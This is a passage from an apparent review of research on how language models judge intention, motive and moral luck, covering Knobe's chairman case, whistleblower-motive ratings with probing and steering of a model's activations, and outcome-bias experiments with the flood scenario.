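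### The chairman who didn't care

*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) provides the best-known evidence that people's moral views affect this inference. In its main story, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one version the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help it. Either way, the chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect follows.

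Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one version or the other. Among those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. For another pair of stories, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, the figures were 77 and 30 per cent.

The chairman did neither thing intentionally under the definition Cushman started from, because he foresaw the effect but didn't want it. Most people agree when the effect is good, but say he acted intentionally when it is bad. They also blame him more for the bad effect than they praise him for the good one. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that the replication project Many Labs 2 put the case to more than 7,500 people. On seven-point scales, they gave the chairman 6.03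 for blame when he harmed the environment and 2.54 for praise when he helped it.

Philosophers still argue about what this finding means. Replying to the critics Adams and Steadman, Knobe notes that they accept the finding about ordinary language. They dispute whether it reveals anything beyond how people use the word "intentionally". Other critics call the effect a bias that distorts a concept with no moral content. A defender could answer that the chairman's two replies aren't equivalent, since being willing to cause harm is a fault and being unmoved by a benefit is hardly one. On that view, people who say he harmed the environment intentionally are responding to something real about his attitude.

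### Counting the outcome twice

Whichever side is right, the effect makes intention and outcome harder to separate. A bad result can make a verdict harsher directly. It can also lead the judge to see a worse intention, which makes the verdict harsher again. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) formalises this inference for a theory on which people see suffering and infer that somebody meant it. In its formula, the intention that people infer depends both on the actual intention and on whether the result was good or bad. A simple linear version shows what this does to the measurements:

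inferred intention = stated intention + g × outcome

verdict = a × inferred intention + b × outcome

Here a and b are the weights that the judge gives to intention and outcome, and g is how far a bad outcome raises the inferred intention. Substituting the first line into the second gives:

outcome effect = b + a × g

In the chairman case, g is about 0.59, the gap between 82 and 23 per cent. Suppose a judge adds two points of blame for a harmful intention and one point for a harmful outcome. The measured outcome effect is 1 + 2 × 0.59, or 2.18 points, and more than half of it comes from the judge's view of the intention. Another judge with the same weights might call all bad side effects intentional but no good ones, which makes g equal to 1 and the outcome effect 3 points. The two judges' intention shares are 0.48 and 0.40, although both give intention two-thirds of the total weight.

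The 0.59 figure is only an illustration, because the chairman case isn't a clean test of outcomes. He knows in advance what the programme will do, so the two versions differ in what he foresaw as well as in what happened. A clean test would keep his expectations the same and change only the result. The cross-country evidence that people ascribe more intention after a worse outcome suggests that g would still be above zero in such a test. Researchers can check by asking the model in a separate session what the person intended. If its answers change with the outcome while the stated intention stays the same, part of the outcome effect is a change in the inferred intention.

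### Models and the chairman

Almeida and colleagues gave the chairman case to four models from 2023 and collected 100 answers from each. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional every time and the help unintentional every time. On a measure of association from 0 to 1, these three models scored 1.00 and Llama 2 scored 0.39, compared with about 0.59 for Knobe's participants.

The models' unanimous answers don't show that they hold the view more strongly than a typical person does. Most people also say "intentional" for the harm and "unintentional" for the help, so a model that always gives the majority answer will say "intentional" 100 per cent of the time for the harm and 0 per cent for the help, compared with 82 and 23 per cent of people. That makes g equal to 1 in the formula above. The models also rated blame or praise before they answered the question about intention,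 as the human participants did, so the earlier rating may have influenced the later answer.

Models of that period disagreed with people, and with one another, about how much praise the chairman deserved for bringing about a benefit he said he didn't care about. Claude 2.1 gave him 3 out of 6 for praise every time. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought*, GPT-3.5 gave him the highest possible praise in 99.2 per cent of its answers.

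These results are now history, but the side-effect effect has persisted in newer models. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, reran both of Knobe's experiments as part of a set of 12 classic studies, using models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They scored each model by the probability that its answers and people's answers support the same conclusion:

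agreement = p(people) × p(model) + (1 − p(people)) × (1 − p(model))

Each p is the probability that the effect exists, given that group's data. Human evidence for the side-effect effect is so strong that p(people) is close to 1, which makes the score roughly equal to p(model). A reversed effect scores near zero. Four models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's study, compared with 0.397 for single models across all the studies.

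The chairman story is more than twenty years old, so Liu and colleagues also checked for familiarity by rewriting the materials. Agreement was 0.924 when they changed the wording and 0.916 when they replaced names with general descriptions. They also asked models to identify the study. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in every run and GPT-OSS-120b in 5 per cent of runs, yet they scored 0.998 and 0.997 respectively. Evidently, a model doesn't need to name the experiment to reproduce it. It could still have learned the pattern from discussions of the case, and Liu and colleagues accept that their controls don't rule out every way this could happen.

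A high agreement score shows that the effect exists in these models and runs in the same direction as in humans, but not how large it is, so newer models may or may not still answer unanimously. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found a larger effect in fine-tuned models than in their pretrained versions.

### Harm as a means or a side effect

The harm the chairman caused was a by-product of his plan. If he had needed to damage the environment to make his profit, the case for calling the harm intentional would be much stronger. Nie and colleagues tested models on this contrast with stories that also differed in other ways. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead used matched versions of each story. GPT-4 wrote these by filling in the details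 of a fixed causal template.

In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which would temporarily deprive residents of it. Versions of the story differ in whether the loss is a means to better facilities or a side effect of the work, whether it would have happened anyway because the city had ordered construction, and whether Noor renovates the park or fails to stop a colleague from doing so. A hundred people rated how permissible the conduct was and whether the character intended the bad result. Fränken and colleagues used only mild harms because severe ones can overshadow the other factors.

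People saw more intention when the harm was a means to an end (a difference of 0.19 in the regression on their ratings) and when it was avoidable (0.33). They also rated the conduct less permissible in both cases, by 0.09 and 0.24 respectively. Whether Noor acted or failed to intervene made no clear difference to perceived intention.

Avoidability affects perceived intention more than whether the harm is a means or a side effect, which is odd because a city order to close the park anyway doesn't change what Noor's plan requires. People may assume that someone who could have avoided a harm was more willing to cause it. Or they may see the avoidable harm as worse and therefore judge it more intentional, as with the chairman. The contrast between means and side effect may also have been weak, because losing the use of a park doesn't itself improve the park's facilities, even if the story describes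 it as a means.

Ratings from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, shifted in the same direction as people's on both contrasts. But the two models' ratings correlated more strongly for permissibility (0.63) than for intention (0.30). Their intention ratings also predicted their permissibility ratings less closely than people's did. Some of this could be noise, since Fränken and colleagues collected only five answers per story from Claude 2.1. Still, the results suggest that models can reach similar verdicts while judging intentions differently.

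### Why a doctor reports a colleague

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) examines that possibility by testing more recent models on the motives behind an act. It reuses Wu and Dreher's case of Dr Bauer, who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing by his colleague, Dr Schmitt, or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a newspaper. The story doesn't give Dr Bauer's motive.

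The judge then rates 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They cover four possible motives:

- duty, such as wanting to do the right thing
- concern for others, such as wanting to help
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- a wish to harm, such as wanting to humiliate others or make them look bad

Brotzeller and colleagues had collected the human ratings from two samples, of 125 and 742 people. Wu and Shi ran Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and four Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. For each version of the story, they asked the models to answer as 200 simulated participants. The table gives the gaps between the models' average ratings and people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud. The last column covers the five models in Wu and Dreher's study, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

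| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | within 0.4 of people, but +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.56 to −1.89 |
| Wish to harm | −0.47 to −0.97 | −0.08 to −1.71 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

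All ten models rated Dr Bauer higher than people did on wanting to help others, and lower on self-interest and wanting to harm. Their ratings still followed some of the human pattern across versions. Gemma's ratings for wanting to harm, like people's, were highest when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper.

When Dr Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated him below the human level on all four motives. Its ratings were charitable in attributing less malice to him, but not in giving him less credit for good motives, including duty (0.37 points lower) and concern for others (0.85 lower).

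In Wu and Dreher's data, people and models interpreted the decision to speak up differently. People rated Dr Bauer as no more concerned for others when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, and they rated his wish to harm 0.66 points higher. The five models rated his concern for others 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when he reported the fraud, while their ratings of his wish to harm changed by −0.38 to +0.49 points. People seem to regard a whistleblower as dutiful but possibly hostile, whereas the models mostly did not infer hostility.

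The models' ratings of Dr Bauer's character were also less strongly associated with a perceived wish to harm than people's ratings were. In the human data, a higher rating for that motive went with a lower rating for character, with a regression coefficient between −0.13 and −0.15. In most of the models the coefficient was between −0.07 and +0.01, and the difference from people was statistically significant in four of the five. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models generally weighed intentions more heavily than people do. The evidence is only suggestive, because each model rated motives and character in a single answer and rated malice so low that there was little variation to analyze.

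### Motives in the model's own words

Rating scales that ask about malice suggest the idea to the person or model answering. To see whether a model would mention malice unprompted, Wu and Shi used a similar story in which an insurance employee, Stephan, learns that colleagues have misled customers. Brotzeller and colleagues had already asked 201 people to explain Stephan's behaviour in their own words. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified all the answers without being told which came from people. Its results for the human answers correlated at 0.91 with those of Brotzeller and colleagues.

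Wu and Shi also tried two additions to the story. One gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues. The other, a sentence of similar length, was about moving an armchair in his flat. They included it to check whether any added background would have the same effect. The table shows how often each set of answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, armchair added | Gemma, grudge added |
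|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported it inside the company | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

This is 23 of the 201 people, compared with one of the model's 400 completions of the original story. Brevity doesn't explain the gap, because people and the model named about the same number of motives per answer in the version where Stephan reports the problem inside the company. In that version, nearly 12 per cent of people still mentioned malice, while none of the completions did.

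The grudge results show that the model can attribute malice when the story gives a reason for it. They don't show whether it then attributes too much or too little, because no human participants read the version with the grudge. People's answers to the original story also don't establish what Stephan really wanted. About one person in nine suspected him of malice without any particular evidence, and the model was arguably right not to. Psychologists have linked excessive suspicion of hostile intent to paranoia and to aggression in children, so suspecting malice less often than people do isn't necessarily a fault.

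The free text gives much less support to the idea that models exaggerate good motives. When Stephan reported the problem, whether inside the company or to the regulator, duty appeared in 72 to 74 per cent of people's answers but in 35 per cent of the completions. Concern for others appeared in 87 per cent of completions and 49 per cent of people's answers when he reported it inside the company, but in 19 per cent of completions and 54 per cent of people's answers when he told the regulator. At least 42 of the 100 completions for the regulator version contained none of the four motives. When Stephan kept quiet, self-interest appeared in every completion and in 81 per cent of people's answers.

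These percentages also change with details that shouldn't matter. Adding the irrelevant sentence about the armchair raised mentions of duty from 35 to 72 per cent when Stephan reported the problem inside the company, but lowered them from 35 to 9 per cent when he told the regulator. Malice remained nearly absent after the sentence was added, so that finding is more reliable.

### Comparing ratings with activations

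A model might give malice a low rating because its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, contain little sign of malice. Or the activations might contain a clear sign of malice and the model might still give a low rating, perhaps because its training discouraged answers that accuse a whistleblower of spite. Likewise, the model might give duty and concern high ratings with or without clear signs of them in its activations. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these possibilities with linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a feature can be read from a model's activations.

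The researchers needed texts with known motives to train the probes, so they wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing the motive each time. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he does it because he believes in following rules, because the dog is alone all day, because he wants the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Three volunteers who judged the texts agreed with the intended motive 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a probe for each motive to distinguish the texts that state that motive from the rest, using Gemma's activations just before the model gives a rating.

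The probe's output and the model's rating are in different units, so Wu and Shi put both on a common scale:

position = (value for the story − average for opposite motive) / (average for stated motive − average for opposite motive)

They treated duty as the opposite of a wish to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. Suppose texts that state duty get an average rating of 5.0 for duty and texts that state a wish to harm get 2.5. A rating of 5.5 for Dr Bauer then has a position of (5.5 − 2.5) / (5.0 − 2.5), or 1.2. If the rating's position is higher than the probe's, the rating shows more of the motive than the probe detects. If it is lower, the model may represent more of the motive than its rating shows.

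Wu and Shi fixed their predictions and methods in advance, then ran 200 new simulated participants per version. These are the positions for the two versions on which they had agreed to base their conclusions:

| Motive | Compliance department: probe | Compliance department: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
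| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and a wish to harm, the ratings and the probe's values are both near zero, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little of either motive and that its ratings reflect this. For duty and concern, the ratings are well above the probe's values, so they conclude that the model adds good motives when it answers. The probe for self-interest also finds almost nothing, so the low value for concern doesn't mean that Gemma represents Dr Bauer as selfish.

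The conclusion about malice depends on the probe being able to detect it. When Wu and Shi added a statement that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe's value rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the probe's value by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. An irrelevant remark that he acted on a Tuesday afternoon had little effect. The probe therefore detects both stated and implied malice.

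A small amount of suppression is harder to rule out. The ratings for a wish to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 below the probe's values, as would be expected if the model were suppressing something, and a gap of that size is over half the shift that a grudge produces. For self-interest, the probe may be unreliable. When a sentence made the two doctors rivals for a job, Gemma's rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 but the probe's value rose by only 0.03, so the probe largely failed to detect a motive that had evidently affected the model's rating.

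The surplus of good motives is statistically clearer, and it remained when Wu and Shi chose different zero points for the scale. Gemma rated Dr Bauer higher for duty than it rated people in the training texts whose sense of duty was explicit. That could be exaggeration, but reporting medical fraud is more serious than reporting a dog, so it may be reasonable to agree more strongly that Dr Bauer wanted to follow a moral obligation. The probe also learned to tell motives apart, which is not quite the same as measuring how strong they are.

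### Changing the motive inside the model

A probe can find information the model doesn't use, so Wu and Shi changed Gemma's activations directly, a technique called steering. For each motive, they took the difference between the average activations for texts that state it and texts that state its opposite. They added a multiple of that difference just before the model gave its rating, pushing up the motives the model underrated and pushing down those it overrated.

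Adding 0.88 of the difference for a wish to harm raised that rating to the human average. It also reduced the underestimate of self-interest from 0.89 points to 0.06, but increased the overestimate of concern for others from 0.53 points to 0.78. Pushing up self-interest had similar effects and increased that overestimate to 1.15. The intervention seems to make the model rate Dr Bauer's motives as worse in general, while still rating him as wanting to help.

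The rating for duty, by contrast, hardly moved until the push reached 0.8 of the full difference, and then it fell steeply. By the time the duty rating matched the human average, the rating for concern was 0.81 points below people's. No single change reproduced the human ratings for all four motives.

The steering shows that these directions in the activations can affect the ratings, which a probe alone can't show. It doesn't prove that weak signals along them cause the original gap, since a strong enough push might raise a rating that was low for some other reason. If Wu and Shi are right about the causes, a developer could correct exaggerated duty ratings by calibrating the output against human data, but calibrating malice ratings the same way would only make them higher than the model's activations support.

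### How far the charity extends

The probe and steering results come from one model with 12 billion parameters. The Claude models gave similar ratings, but nobody outside Anthropic can examine their activations, so the cause could be different. The prompts also told the models to answer as a particular member of the German public would. The ratings may therefore reflect a model's prediction of that person's answer, which could differ from the judgment it would give a user who asked about Dr Bauer.

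A more basic limit is that both stories are about whistleblowing, where the person who acts has mostly done something good. The chairman did something bad, and the 2023 models showed the opposite pattern in his case, calling the harm intentional more consistently than people did. Both results would make sense if models infer how good an intention is from how good the act is. Silence about fraud fits this explanation only partly. Gemma attributed the silent employee's behaviour to self-interest every time and rated the silent doctor lower than people did on duty and concern, but it also rated the doctor lower on self-interest and wish to harm.

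A direct test would keep the report but change whether it was justified. Suppose Dr Bauer reports Dr Schmitt to the authorities and an audit finds that the bills were correct. If a model then attributes at least as much malice to Dr Bauer as people do, it judges whistleblowers' motives more charitably than people do only when the whistleblowers are right. If it still attributes less, it is also more charitable to people whose actions hurt someone innocent, and it would tend to excuse harm wherever the motive is unclear. It could do so even if it gave intentions no more weight than people do.

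## How a bad outcome changes a model's verdict

A judge who cares mostly about intentions should hardly change a verdict when only the result changes. Almeida and colleagues tested this on the same four models from 2023 that they had used for the chairman case. They repeated two experiments that Kneer and Skoczeń had run on people, about Ms Russel, the strawberry farmer who spends her flood protection money on kitchens. Three of the four models reacted to the flood far more strongly than people did, measured in standard deviations.

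### One ending at a time

Each model first estimated the chance of a flood without knowing whether the river would stay low or flood the workers' lodgings. Almeida and colleagues then returned that answer to the model together with one of the two endings, and asked for six ratings in a single reply:

- objective probability: how likely a flood had been from an objective point of view
- subjective probability: how far Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood (reversed, so that a higher score means a flood should have seemed likelier to her)
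- recklessness: whether she was aware of a substantial risk
- negligence: whether she should have been aware of one
- blame: how blameworthy she was for not installing the protection
- punishment: how much punishment she deserved for it

Out of 100 attempts per model, GPT-4 gave 99 usable replies, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28. Most of the unusable replies had too many numbers, too few or none. Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes answered questions on a 1 to 7 scale with numbers between 10 and 70, which Almeida and colleagues converted to the original scale.

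Measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), the outcome affected all six ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 more than it affected any rating from people. Its largest effect in people was on punishment, at 0.83, while its effects in the three models were between 1.43 and 5.97.

The recklessness rating is perhaps the most revealing, because it concerns what Ms Russel was aware of, and in the story she believed there would be no flood. The ending hardly affected people's ratings (d = 0.12, which could easily be chance). It affected Claude 2.1's much more (d = 5.21), and the effect was also statistically significant in GPT-4 and Llama 2. A model that infers a state of mind from a result, which Kupfer and colleagues call "backwards inference", counts the outcome twice.

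Gemini Pro's ratings of objective and subjective probability shifted a great deal (d = 3.00 and 2.70), but its other four ratings showed no reliable change. If its 28 replies were split evenly between the endings, a test would miss an effect on blame as large as people's about 70 per cent of the time. The test would detect an effect of 1.43 about 95 per cent of the time, so Gemini Pro probably did differ from the other three models. But it failed to answer in 72 of 100 attempts, so it may not have handled the task properly in the other 28.

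Llama 2's results should also be read with caution, because its estimates already differed between the two groups (d = 0.60) before it read the ending. The flood can't have caused this difference, which arose either by chance or because the discarded replies were unevenly split between the groups. The difference doesn't fully account for effects of 1.43 or more, but it makes their exact size doubtful.

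### How many points on the scale

The models' answers varied less than people's, which inflates the models' d. Converting the effects to points on the seven-point scale avoids this, as far as the published figures allow. Kneer and Skoczeń give a confidence interval for each human difference, and its midpoint is the difference in points. Dividing each midpoint by its d gives the human standard deviation. The standard deviations for the six ratings average 1.61, almost exactly the 1.62 that Almeida and colleagues report, so both papers evidently used the same scale.

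For the models, Almeida and colleagues give only an average standard deviation of 0.88 across all models and ratings. Claude 2.1's standard deviation could be much lower. In the chairman case, the models' blame ratings for the harm had an average standard deviation of 0.30. The table converts Claude 2.1's effects using both 0.88 and 0.30. It leaves out objective probability, for which Almeida and colleagues give no separate figure.

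| Rating | People: d | People: points | Claude 2.1: d | Claude 2.1: points if SD is 0.30 | Claude 2.1: points if SD is 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective probability | 0.49 | 0.77 | 5.97 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Recklessness | 0.12 | 0.22 | 5.21 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Negligence | 0.46 | 0.77 | 5.77 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Blame | 0.56 | 1.01 | 4.47 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Punishment | 0.83 | 1.35 | 2.86 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

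On either assumption, Claude 2.1's judgments of what the farmer knew and should have known shifted at least twice as much as people's. Its shift in blame might be only slightly larger than people's, and its shift in punishment might be no larger. Almeida and colleagues don't report separate effects for GPT-4 and Llama 2. An effect at the bottom of the reported range, 1.43, would be 0.4 to 1.3 points, so some of these models' effects may be no larger than the human ones.

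The same paper also analyzes the raw ratings, which avoids the problem with d. In this analysis, the effect of the ending differs among the five kinds of judge (people and the four models) for all six ratings. But Gemini Pro's blame and punishment ratings barely changed with the ending, and that alone could produce some of the differences.

These results suggest that models take outcomes into account, but we can't calculate an intention share from them because Ms Russel means well in both versions. A model that doubled both the intention effect and the outcome effect found in people would react twice as strongly to the flood and still have the same intention share as people. This is a real possibility, since Almeida and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate many human effects.

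### Both endings side by side

In the other experiment, each model read about two farmers, Ms Russel and Ms Miller, who made the same decision but had different luck. It then rated both on all six questions in one reply. GPT-4 gave 99 usable replies, Llama 2 gave 90, Claude 2.1 gave 86 and Gemini Pro gave 27.

When people compared the two farmers, the outcome's effect on most of their judgments became small. GPT-4's ratings of the farmers did not reliably differ on either kind of probability, on recklessness or on negligence. It put the objective chance of a flood at 50 per cent for both farmers in all 99 replies. But it still gave more blame and punishment to the farmer whose lodgings flooded.

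| Rating | People, both endings: d | GPT-4, both endings | Claude 2.1, one ending: d | Claude 2.1, both endings: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective probability | at most 0.26 | no reliable difference | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | at most 0.26 | no reliable difference | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 0.26 | no reliable difference | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 0.49 | higher after the flood | 4.47 | 6.37 |
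| Punishment | 0.63 | higher after the flood | 2.86 | 5.62 |

GPT-4's average ratings follow the human pattern, but its individual answers probably don't. Among people, a minority produced the difference in average blame. For GPT-4, the test statistics for blame and punishment were both above 35.9. If Almeida and colleagues used a paired test, as Kneer and Skoczeń did, the average gap was at least 3.6 times its standard deviation, which is possible only if GPT-4 gave the unlucky farmer more blame in over nine replies out of ten.

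GPT-4 rated two farmers as equally careless but blamed one of them more. By the standard that Kneer and Skoczeń apply to people, an effect that remains after the comparison is part of the judge's concept of blame, so outcomes were part of whatever concept GPT-4 applied. This difference in blame is the result from the two experiments that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that models favour intentions.

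When Claude 2.1 saw both farmers, it distinguished less between their states of mind, though still much more than people did. It rated the objective probability about the same for both (d = 0.22, not statistically significant), but its effect sizes for blame and punishment grew. Llama 2's effect sizes grew to between 3.32 and 6.01 for every rating except subjective probability. Gemini Pro did not reliably distinguish between the farmers on any of the six ratings.

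The growth may be partly an artefact of less varied answers. If Claude 2.1's answers became 30 per cent less varied, the effect on its blame ratings would rise from 4.47 to 6.37 even if the difference in points stayed the same. If they became about half as varied, that would account for the rise in the effect on punishment. We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened, because the average standard deviation given for the models in this experiment is 7.19. That is impossible on a seven-point scale, so it must combine ratings out of 100 with ratings out of seven.

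The two experiments also differ in more than the number of endings, since only the single-ending one asked for estimates beforehand. Among people, the effect on punishment was 0.83 with those estimates and 1.18 without them. If estimating first also reduces the effect in models, leaving out that step could have made the effects larger in the two-farmer version. That might explain some of Llama 2's increase, and it would make GPT-4's equal ratings of negligence more impressive.

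### Hindsight, updating or recognition

Hindsight bias would explain fairly well the results in which a model saw only one ending. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), who studied the bias in negligence cases, warned that it can make precautions that seemed reasonable beforehand look inadequate afterwards. A language model computes every rating with the flood already in its context, and it has no separate record of how the risk looked before. Even when Almeida and colleagues showed a model its own earlier estimate, its later ratings still shifted.

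But a judge can also raise the estimated risk after a flood without any bias. Nobes and colleagues make this point about people. Suppose a judge doesn't know the river and thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 50 per cent. Before learning the ending, the judge should put the chance of a flood at 27.5 per cent. A flood is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right, so Bayes' rule gives:

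after a flood: P(high risk) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025) = 0.91, so the estimated chance is 46 per cent

after no flood: P(high risk) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475) = 0.34, so the estimated chance is 21 per cent

The two estimates are 25 points apart, but the judge has made no mistake. The flood story even gives the judge a reason to update this way, because in the harmless ending the river was low all season, which suggests the risk really was small that year. But the judge shouldn't blame Ms Russel for failing to use information that nobody had at the time.

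GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's ratings of probability and negligence differ less when the models see both endings, but this doesn't show whether bias or updating caused the larger gaps when they saw only one. Someone who sees the two cases together may notice the bias and correct it. A judge who updates by Bayes' rule would also give both farmers the same figure, 43 per cent in the example above, because both endings are evidence about the same river.

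A third possibility is that GPT-4 recognised the type of comparison. Philosophy and law texts contain many pairs like the two drunk drivers, usually to show that both people were equally careless. A model that had learned this could give equal ratings for negligence without reasoning about the river. It might also have learned that the law punishes carelessness more severely when it causes harm, which would account for the difference in punishment. Almeida and colleagues note that the flood experiments were very recent when they ran the models, so the models are less likely to have memorised those results, but this type of example is old. The 50 per cent may also simply reflect the fact that one of the two farms flooded.

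Recognising the pair can't explain the large effects that appear when a model is given only one ending. It also doesn't fit Llama 2, whose ratings of the two farmers' negligence moved further apart when it was given both. Perhaps being asked to rate two nearly identical cases leads some models to base their ratings on whatever differs between them. People, by contrast, seem to feel pressure to be consistent.

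### Experiments that would separate them

Updating obeys a rule that hindsight bias breaks. If a judge revises the estimated risk by Bayes' rule, the estimates after each ending, weighted by how likely the judge thought that ending was, must average out to the original estimate:

0.275 × 0.46 + 0.725 × 0.205 ≈ 0.275

A judge might start at 27.5 per cent, go up to 60 per cent after a flood and stay at 27.5 per cent after a dry year. The weighted average is 36 per cent, well above the starting point, so the judge has overreacted to the flood. Almeida and colleagues collected all the estimates needed for this test, before and after the ending. Their paper compares the estimates between the endings but doesn't report this test.

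Stating the risk would also help, as in Kneer and Skoczeń's version with an expert witness. If a model accepts the expert's estimate, the outcome gives it no reason to revise the probability, so any remaining gap between outcomes in its probability ratings would point to hindsight bias. If blame still differed when probability and negligence ratings were equal, that would mean the harm affects blame directly. When people judged the version with neither an expert nor early estimates, perceived probability and negligence accounted for nearly all of the flood's effect on blame but only about a third of its effect on punishment.

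Researchers could also test for hindsight bias where there is nobody to blame. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes such a test, which checks whether a model's estimate moves towards the true value once the model has seen it. A model that shows the bias there probably has general difficulty setting known facts aside. If it shows the bias only in stories about wrongdoing, blame may be driving its estimate of the risk, as Mark Alicke argues it does in people.

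To test whether a model recognizes the textbook example, a researcher could hide the matched pair among several farmers who differ in other ways, such as the size of the farm or the state of the kitchens. A model relying on the example should then rate the pair less equally. Including two farmers with the same luck would show whether the model gives different ratings simply because it is asked for two.

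The wording of the ending also needs a control, because in the harmful version the worker and his children die "a slow and painful death". Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion to moral situations and found that negative emotions generally made models rate the conduct as less acceptable. The additions reversed up to 20 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts, while people showed no such systematic shift. Some of the apparent outcome effect could therefore be a reaction to distressing language, and describing the same deaths in the flat style of an accident report would show how much.

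### The missing tests on newer models

No known study has tested a model from 2025 or 2026 for moral luck or outcome bias, or compared how such a model judges accidental and attempted harm. This gap includes reasoning models from those years, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The size of the outcome effect in current models is therefore unknown.

Several recent experiments come close to testing moral luck. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) has reasoning models rate blame and punishment for negligent or wrongful acts. In one story, Dave, a used car salesman, sells a car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. All the stories end in harm because the experiment varies the emotion that the researchers induce before the judgment, rather than the outcome. A second version in which the customer sells the car before the defect appears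 would test whether the outcome changes the model's verdict on Dave. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses only scenarios with bad outcomes.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a 2026 study of healthcare decisions, also comes close to testing how a bad outcome changes a verdict. In its vignettes, two patients need the same scarce treatment, and one of them has a history of a habit such as heavy drinking or smoking. Models and people rate that patient's responsibility for the habit separately from responsibility for the illness, which is useful for studying luck. But the patient is always ill, so the study doesn't include a comparison with someone who drank just as much and stayed healthy.

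Legal uses of models are no better covered. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists hindsight bias among the known biases of human judges. According to the paper, research has not explored how such biases show up in models used for judicial work. Its experiments test for other biases, based on how virtuous a victim seems and how favourable an impression someone makes.

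The effect may have changed, but the evidence on how is mixed. Saim and Jiang found that emotional wording affected more capable models less, so any part of the outcome effect that comes from grim language has probably shrunk. But newer models still show the side-effect effect. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues report that three models judged team members by what they actually contributed rather than by what would have happened otherwise. A model that attends to what actually happened might also be sensitive to luck, though people have some control over their contribution to a joint task and none over bad luck such as a storm.

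Even repeating the flood experiments on current models would cover only half of the four-case design. Ms Russel never wants anyone to drown, so the experiments measure the outcome effect only when the intention is neutral. Among the Beijing students, the outcome mattered less than half as much when the person meant harm. A model could react strongly to the flood but judge a poisoner the same whether or not the victim survives. Its average outcome effect would then be half the effect measured with the flood story, and its intention share would be higher as a result.

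## How models judge carelessness, responsibility and blame

Most people who cause harm don't intend it but have still done something wrong. A driver looks at a phone, a supervisor doesn't check an intern's work, or a smoker ignores a doctor's warning. Judging them requires asking what they knew, what they could have done and whose job it was to prevent the harm.

### From causing harm to deserving blame

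Attribution theory, the part of psychology that studies how people explain events and hold one another accountable for them, separates three judgments. Causation is whether someone's conduct contributed to the harm. Responsibility is how far that person is accountable for it, given their control, knowledge and freedom. Blame is moral criticism, and it also depends on whether the person had a good reason or an excuse. Someone can cause harm without being responsible for it, or be responsible without deserving blame.

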